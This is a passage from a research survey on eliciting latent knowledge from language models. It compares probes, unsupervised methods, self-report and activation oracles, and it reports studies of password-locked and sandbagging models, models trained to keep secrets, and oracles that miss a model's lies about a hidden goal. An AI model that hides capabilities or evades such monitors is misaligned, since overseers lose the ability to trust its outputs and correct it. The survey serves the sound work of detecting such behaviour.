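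*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's answers, so the most coherent answers have the shortest description under the pretrained model. Optimizing coherence improves accuracy if the pretrained model's prior is close to the process that generates the correct answers. The poem task doesn't meet this condition, because nothing in ordinary text suggests that a poem is better for mentioning the sun.

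In that task, the search may have failed even though the wanted labels had a high score. Suppose that after seeing examples labelled by its own idea of quality, the model gives each further label a probability of 0.8. Encoding 1,000 labels would then take about 322 bits. If the model could detect the sun rule from examples and predict each label with a probability of 0.99, encoding them would take only about 15 bits. A search that starts from a few random labels might still never find this rule. Comparing the scores of the two labellings would show whether the objective or the search caused the failure. The objective could also favour a simple but irrelevant rule over a subtle and correct one, because the simple rule can be easier to predict.

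### Cues of different strengths

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) tested a wider range of methods, including CCS, the principal component method and "easy-to-hard" probes, which learn from correct labels on an easier task (here, judging whether one number is larger than another). It replaced ICM with bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels examples and then uses those labels in prompts to label them again. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) had found that bootstrapping produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

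Their main test used GSM8K questions, each with one right and one wrong solution. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to judge which solution was more correct. The researchers then added one of three cues, which favoured one of the solutions at random.

| Cue | What changed | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions | Fell by more than 10 points |
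| Punctuation | One solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution was in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer was the most salient cue, but they inferred this from the falls in accuracy and did not measure salience separately. A professor's answer, unlike punctuation, is also normally good evidence, so the model may have had a reason to use it. One could test the salience explanation by counting how many labels a probe needs to learn each cue from the activations and checking whether the cues that need the fewest labels cause the largest falls.

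In two other datasets, the rival feature was already in the text, and naming the task in the prompt was often not enough to make that task the most salient. The first dataset contains statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled separately for political leaning and factual correctness. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, the methods mostly picked out political leaning, as intended. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, their answers still matched political leaning better than correctness, except for those from ensembles of principal component probes. The second dataset contains online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods picked out toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

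Salience also depends on the mix of examples. In a balanced dataset, a truth signal of ±1 has a variance of 1. If 99% of the examples are true, its variance is only 4 × 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04, about the same as that of a balanced rival feature one fifth as strong. Canavan and colleagues tested such imbalance on sequences of computer commands, a few of which installed malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which did not use those examples and reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. But variance does not explain every result, because CCS and the principal component method did at least as well with only wrong maths solutions in the training set as with a balanced set.

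The study did not test finetuning on weak labels. A random cue might do less harm there, because it would not predict the training labels. It would do more harm if the weak supervisor also followed the professor, since its labels would then agree with the cue too often and the strong model could learn to follow the professor too. An experiment could test this by giving both models the same prompts and varying how strongly the supervisor relies on the professor.

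### Models trained to give wrong answers on cue

The experiments so far add a distraction to the text. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) instead trained models to give wrong answers in certain contexts. They finetuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and, if it contained "Bob", to make a systematic error, such as accepting sums whose first digit was one too high.

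The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could have learned to detect either. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two often differ. The ambiguity in what a probe learns is a small version of the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator.

The table shows how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance the probes closed. This PGR uses AUROC instead of accuracy. The lower end of the gap is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the upper end is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

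| Probe | Trained on all Alice's questions | Trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| First principal component | 66% | 54% |

Truth was therefore still fairly easy to find when the model's output was wrong. Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while some probes on later layers followed Bob's answers. The later layers still represented the truth, since a probe on the final layer trained with correct labels from Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 on hard questions, close to the 0.867 for Alice's prompts. The late probes trained on Alice's prompts had learned a different feature that fitted their training data equally well.

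Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer whose probe achieves at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance on the training context. If the best AUROC is 0.90, which is 0.40 above chance, this is the first layer to reach 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. Choosing the highest-scoring layer could favour a later layer, where a probe is more likely to follow the model's output.

CCS and the principal component method were less accurate but rarely switched to Bob's answers. Their main attraction is that they can use examples nobody can label, but training them on all the prompts, including Bob's, lowered the PGR on Bob's hard questions from 54% to 15% for CCS and to 36% for the principal component method.

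These models are an easier case than a model that developed its errors on its own. The training usually changed only a small add-on to the weights, and finetuning all the weights reduced the average PGR from 56% to 53%. A name in the prompt also marked when the model would be wrong. Mallen and colleagues note that a model might answer every question with one untruthful mechanism that happens to be correct wherever people can check. A probe trained on those checkable questions would then have no truthful context to learn from.

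### Remedies and how far they got

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove rival features before searching. They average the two activations in each contrast pair, which cancels anything that reverses between the two texts, including truth. They then group pairs with similar averages. Within each group, they subtract the mean of the "positive" texts from those texts and do the same for the "negative" texts, a step they call Cluster-Norm. If one group contains all the prompts in which Alice likes the film, the agreement signal a·l is the same for every "positive" text in it. Subtracting the mean removes that signal but not truth, which still varies within the group. The table shows their results on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

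| Distraction | Method | Usual normalization | Cluster-Norm | Probe with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | First principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | First principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Cluster-Norm did not make the methods less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. It also did not appreciably improve the results when Canavan and colleagues applied it to the maths questions with a professor's answer. One possible reason is that the professor gives a different number each time, so the prompts may not form neat groups as they do when Alice says only "positive" or "negative".

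Another remedy is to add correctly labelled examples from an easier task. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss and the supervised loss on the easy examples. The unlabelled examples should help the probe find features that matter in the hard task, and the easy ones should exclude features unrelated to truth. This helped in some tests but not reliably. Easy examples exclude a rival feature only if that feature differs from the truth on those examples. Comparisons of numbers, for instance, might not exclude features related to professors or political opinions, because they mention neither. Shrivastava and colleagues also warn that training on easy data works less well when the hard data are very different.

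Canavan and colleagues also combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the leading principal components. One version takes a majority vote, reversing a new probe's answers unless they match the others' on more than half of the examples. Another gives more weight to probes that do better on the easy task, so that a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on that task counts about 55 times as much as one at chance. Ensembles of principal components were the only method to follow factual correctness more than political leaning on the PolitiFact statements, but no ensemble did well on every test. A majority vote can't correct for a rival feature that most of the probes follow.

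Standardizing the prompts takes less work. On Mistral-7B, Mallen and colleagues found that CCS closed 67% of the gap with a single prompt format but none of it with a mixture of ten or more. Putting the varied texts in a fixed frame that ended "Is the statement factually correct?" raised this to 52%. The same frame lowered the score of logistic regression on contrast pairs from 83% to 65%, so it is worth testing separately for each kind of probe.

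### Looking for a rival feature

These results suggest running several checks before trusting a labelling, whether it comes from an unsupervised method or a model finetuned on weak labels.

1. Train a probe on some correct labels to see whether the model represents the wanted feature at all. If this probe fails too, a rival feature may not be the problem.
2. List plausible rivals, such as length, tone, the source of each example, political leaning, an opinion in the prompt and the weak supervisor's answer. Measure how many labels a probe needs to learn each one, and compare this with the number it needs for the wanted feature.
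3. Collect correct labels for examples on which the truth and a suspected rival disagree. If they agree on 80% of examples, a labelling that copies the rival is 80% accurate overall but always wrong on the rest. Fifty of these examples are enough to distinguish a labelling that follows the truth on 80% of them from one that follows the rival on 80%.
4. Add a cue to the prompts at random, such as a stated opinion, and count how often the answers change to match it.
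5. Repeat the search with other prompts, starting weights and mixes of examples. If the runs fall into two groups that give different answers, as they did with Alice's views on companies, inspect the examples on which the groups disagree.
6. Test the probe in a context where the model's output is known to be wrong, and compare middle layers with late ones.

Even without correct labels for the hard examples, it may be possible to detect that the model processes them differently. Mallen and colleagues recorded the scores of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new examples departed from the usual pattern. The best version of this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. It can be used to flag unreliable answers, but it does not provide the correct ones.

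Without such checks, a rival feature can go unnoticed. It can produce a low CCS loss or a high coherence score, and two methods may agree because both have detected it. It may also match the truth on every example people are able to label. Standard benchmarks help little, because truth is often the most salient feature in them. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could supply the correct labels needed to test the detector on those cases, so people might discover its failure only after serious harm.

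## Testing whether the model uses or reports what a probe can read

Even if a probe passes every check for rival features, the feature it reads may not affect what the model writes, and the model may not be able to report it when asked. These two possibilities need separate tests.

| Fact to establish | Test | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the feature | Train a probe and score it on new examples | A classifier that sees only the text, or a probe on a network with random weights |
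| The feature affects the output | Add or remove its direction in the activations and count the answers that change | A change of similar size along other directions |
| The model can state the feature | Ask it, with and without solved examples | A probe with the same number of labels |

For the second test, let v be the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Removing and adding it mean replacing the activation h with

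h′ = h − (v·h)v  or  h′ = h + αv

where α sets the size of the change. The model then completes its computation from h′. In the earlier example of truth and familiarity, a probe could read truth almost perfectly. If the model's later layers based the reply only on familiarity, removing the truth direction would still change no replies.

Removing a direction from a model's activations or adding one can give misleading results. Removal may have no effect because the model has another copy of the feature, or it may do damage because the direction also carries something else the model needs. Adding a large vector can produce activations that never occur with ordinary text. If behaviour changes, the direction can affect the output, but it may not normally do so.

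Researchers often use random directions for comparison, but this is a lenient standard because a random direction is nearly at right angles to the activation, so removing it changes very little. A fairer comparison is a direction along which the activations vary about as much as they do along v.

### Which parts of a truth probe matter to the model

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe into parts to test which ones affected the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to label each one incorrectly as "True" or "False". The layer-20 probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

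They described the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, here 16,384 of them. If dictionary feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ on a given input, the probe's score depends on

w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

The researchers ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by how much a small change in fᵢ would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The researchers also used a third method, choosing the features that best reproduced the probe's score on real inputs, which takes each feature's strength into account. The table shows the effect of removing 16 features chosen by each method.

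| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Most influence on the answer, by gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing a feature that aligns closely with the probe changes little if the feature is rarely active. Rare activation isn't the full explanation, though, because removing the most aligned features changed the probe's score three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. The probe's weights alone were therefore a poor guide to what drove the model's behaviour.

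Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model did use the direction, but many of the features most aligned with it had little effect on the answers. The result is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests.

The direction also did not control honesty. On 800 statements, removing the 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Part of this gap arises because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but the rates also differ: 12% of "True" answers changed, against 4% of "False" answers. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The intervention made the model more likely to answer "False", whether or not the statement was true. These results come from one model, one layer and one task.

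### A failure that a probe can detect but steering does not fix

A direction can affect a model's output without being useful for improving that output. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions. Liu labels a wrong answer "overthinking" if it follows a long chain of reasoning and the model gets the same question right in at least six of ten attempts.

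A probe distinguished overthinking from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, only 4.9 points above the 66.7% from always guessing "other". Its accuracy averaged equally over the two classes was 62.3%. A separate probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

Liu then tried 29 ways of adding fixed vectors to the activations, including differences between average activations, the probe's own weights, and changes to several layers at once. None reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. The same code did change how often the model refused requests, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. Adding a vector that pointed from wrong answers in general towards right ones lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.6 points, while removing ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average.

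One possible reason is that the overthinking direction overlaps heavily with the general difference between wrong and right answers, which the model may need for the task itself. Another is that the signal may be a trace of an error that has already happened, in which case changing it would not undo the error. The probe used the last token of the finished response, and a probe at the end of the question reached only 54.4%, against a chance level of 50%, so the signal arises mostly during the reasoning.

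Although fixed vectors failed, a small nonlinear network that Liu trained to edit the activations improved accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. A probe for correctness was also useful without any intervention. When the system skipped the 40% of questions with the lowest probe scores, accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points. A majority vote over ten attempts reached 72.7% and answered every question, but took ten times as much computation.

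### Asking the model what the probe reads

*Structured but Silent*, from October 2026, compares probes with the models' own answers. Both classify each request by whether it requires outside information, whether it requires further processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes anything, as a booking does. A joint answer counts as correct only if all three parts are correct. The researchers trained the probes on 1,600 labelled requests and gave the models written definitions and four solved examples.

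| Model | Probes, joint accuracy | Model's own answers, joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 54.4% |

Much of this gap may come from the labels. Classifiers trained on the same 1,600 labels, using only the text of the requests, reached 83% to 86%, well above any model's own answers. For Llama, the probes scored 26 points higher than the model's own answers, and the best text classifier scored 18 points higher. The three questions also have eight possible combinations of answers, so four examples could illustrate at most half of them.

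The gap in accuracy between Llama's own answers and the probe depends on the question. On whether a request changes anything, Llama's answers were 98.0% accurate and the probe was 99.2% accurate. On whether a request requires outside information, Llama's answers were 78.8% accurate and the probe was 97.3% accurate. The second distinction is less clear-cut, because a request that the model could answer from memory counts as needing no outside information. The probe may have learned from its labels how to classify such requests. The comparison would be fairer if the model were finetuned on the 1,600 labels or the probes were trained on only four.

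In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues had OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences while they added a vector to the activations of one of them, then asked the model which sentence they had altered. A linear probe trained on 288 labelled trials made the same judgment from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The model had no solved examples, yet the gap between it and the probe nearly closed during pretraining.

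| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | 37.2% | not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in pretraining, the location was almost perfectly decodable, but the model could not report it. By the end, the model reported it well, even though pretraining had not included this task. Rubin and colleagues chose favourable settings, with a vector four times as long as a typical activation, added at the first layer. When they added it at layer 6, the released model's answers were only 37.7% accurate. So a model that reports such a change poorly in one setting may still be able to report it in another.

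The result before pretraining is a reason to interpret probes cautiously. In a further experiment, the researchers left out the instructions and the question and used networks with random weights. A probe reading a token 256 tokens after the list still identified the altered sentence 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.9% when they altered nothing. A random network has learned nothing, so the probe must have been reading a trace that the architecture alone passes along.

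### Facts that a model recognises but does not state

Evidence that models have unstated knowledge is stronger for individual facts, because a probe can't learn one fact from labels for others. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The probes worked best on the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, probing there gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response.

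They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This helped most when the model showed no preference for the correct answer, in some cases raising accuracy by 30 to 40 points. However, on tasks that required different skills from their training tasks, the probes rarely did better than a score based on the model's own output probabilities, so they were not general truth detectors.

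Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition that allows a direct comparison between what a model holds and what it expresses. They collect correct and incorrect answers to a question, score them all, and compute

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

The score can come from the model's outputs or from a probe on its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a clearly higher average K than any score based on its outputs.

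One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Two answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were incorrect, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by their probability put three pairs in the right order (K = 0.375). Asking the model whether each answer was correct, and ranking by the probability of "True", put five in the right order (K = 0.625). The probe ordered all eight correctly (K = 1), but the highest probability it gave, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465, so it would have rejected every answer at the usual threshold of 0.5. K was still 1 because it measures only whether correct answers score higher than incorrect ones.

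The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with up to 1,000 different sampled answers to each. Across three models, K was on average 40% higher in relative terms for the probe than for the best output-based score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best output-based score was always the probability of "True", so asking a model to check an answer brings out some of what it does not produce by itself.

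For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on correct answers that the model gave by default and incorrect answers from more random sampling. This training makes the result harder to dismiss, because a probe that had only learned to recognise likely answers would have given a low rank to one the model never produced.

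The practical gain was small. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. The probe can't help when none of the sampled answers is correct. Adding the correct answer to the candidates in those cases raised accuracy to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the answer.

### Capabilities locked behind a password

In the experiments on facts, researchers had to infer that the model held information it did not express. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid capabilities on purpose, so they knew the model had them. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then finetuned the locked models without using the password.

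For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice exam questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject also recovered performance on others, even when each subject had its own password. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that correct answers in general remained more salient to the model than correct answers in a single subject such as biology.

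The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often did much worse than they did with the password. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers could also unlock a capability, but only if the locked model sometimes produced a good answer.

The main experiments did not include a probe, so they don't show whether one would have predicted how easy these capabilities were to recover. A linear probe is also poorly suited to most of the tasks. It can classify programs as correct or incorrect, but a model may be able to tell them apart without being able to write a correct one. The multiple-choice questions suit a probe better, but they needed the most examples for recovery.

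That may reflect the examples more than salience. Choosing among four options provides at most two bits, so 300 answers provide at most 600. A program of 300 tokens also provides 600 if each token carries two bits (an invented but plausible figure). One demonstration could therefore contain as much information as hundreds of exam answers. To compare tasks, a researcher would have to count bits rather than examples, as Donoway and colleagues do.

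Comparing different kinds of lock would be a cleaner test, because the task could stay the same. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* includes one such comparison, with small models on an artificial task. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it through finetuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes another kind of lock, circuit breaking, which trains both the model's answers and its internal representations to differ when the password is missing.

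One could measure how many labels a probe needs on each kind of locked model without the password, and compare that with how many labels finetuning needs. If the first number predicts the second, salience explains the difference. The prediction might fail because finetuning could remove a lock by changing how the model responds to a missing password, even if no probe could read the capability while the lock was active. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), inserting stored activations from a password restored the full capability, and activations from a wrong password worked just as well.

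Hidden capabilities that arise naturally may be harder to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they first trained most of their models to be good at the task, which may have made the capability unusually salient.

### Activation oracles

A probe answers one question, and someone has to supply labels for it. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave the oracle a prompt with placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text is positive. Near the start of the oracle's computation, they added an activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

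h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This scales v to the same length as h. The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will be used to study. Karvonen and colleagues finetuned it on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after those the activations came from. They then tested it on models that others had finetuned to keep secrets and that were not used in its training.

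In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that inspects a model's internals. In another test, models followed coded instructions that they would not reveal. The oracle recovered these 59% of the time, compared with 52%, but a method that used only prompts did better.

The main difficulty is that the oracle is a capable language model and may work out the answer by itself. If it is given the activations for a question about the little sacs at the end of the bronchioles, it could reconstruct the question and answer "alveoli" from its own knowledge, even if the other model did not represent the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this reconstruction, or text inversion, as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

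To address this problem, Karvonen and colleagues finetuned models on facts, such as a favourite food, about 100 fictional characters. They then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a character's name. The oracle had not trained on these facts, so reconstructing the prompt could not help it. Its accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with 5% for a copy without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. When asked directly, the finetuned models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly, so the oracle extracted some of their knowledge but far from all of it.

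*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses another good control. Models with different secret words process the same neutral reply, so any information about the secret must come from the activations rather than the reply's wording.

An oracle also tends to answer whether or not it has found anything. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. Listing the possible answers and having the oracle score each one worked better. When no list was available, agreement among twenty sampled answers worked best.

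An oracle that detects lies well on average can still miss most of one model's lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests an oracle on eight models that denied having a hidden goal. The oracle separated their lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00, depending on the model. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers, it caught only 18 of 282 lies by a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics, and between 13% and 99% of the lies by each of the other seven models.

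### Did the model know, or did the probe learn the task?

For elicitation, a feature can matter even if the model doesn't use it. Some researchers disagree, but requiring a feature to affect the model's default answers would exclude many latent capabilities. A reliable readout of whether the diamond is still there would be valuable to whoever guards it, even if the system never acted on that information. The probes in Liu's and Gekhman's experiments improved results, though there was no evidence that the model used the same features.

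The opposing argument is that a readout can be accurate even if the model has not learned the task, because the probe may have learned it from traces of the text. Probes could locate altered sentences in random networks, and in *Structured but Silent*, word counts achieved most of the probes' accuracy. An oracle can contribute far more to the answer than a linear probe can, because it has knowledge of its own.

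A model can hold knowledge that it does not use, so interventions don't settle this dispute. The most relevant control changes only the model and keeps the texts, the labels and the type of probe the same. The comparison with random weights does this, but an early checkpoint or a copy from before the model learned the facts in question would be a closer match. The probe's score is evidence of what the original model has learned only if it is higher than the score on the comparison model. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks instead measure how much a probe can memorise.

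Researchers can apply the same control to an oracle by giving it activations from a model that has processed the same text but does not have the secret. This would also detect an oracle that guesses well from the prompt alone.

How much the control matters depends on what the probe could have learned from its labels. In *Inside-Out*, the probe could hardly have learned who a particular person's spouse is from labels about other people's spouses. It could still have learned which kinds of answer are common, such as large record companies, and a classifier given only the text would measure that advantage. In *Structured but Silent*, the probe could have learned the categories themselves from the 1,600 labels. The best text classifier scored 8 points below Llama's probes on the main test and 22 points below on requests with misleading wording. Those differences are better estimates of what the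 activations added than the 26-point gap between the probes and Llama's own answers.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) instead removes the labels. It finetunes a model by reinforcement learning with random rewards and measures how well the model then performs. The rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the model cannot improve by learning the answers from them. Unlike a linear probe, this method changes the model's weights, so it tests what a little training can bring out rather than what was linearly decodable beforehand.
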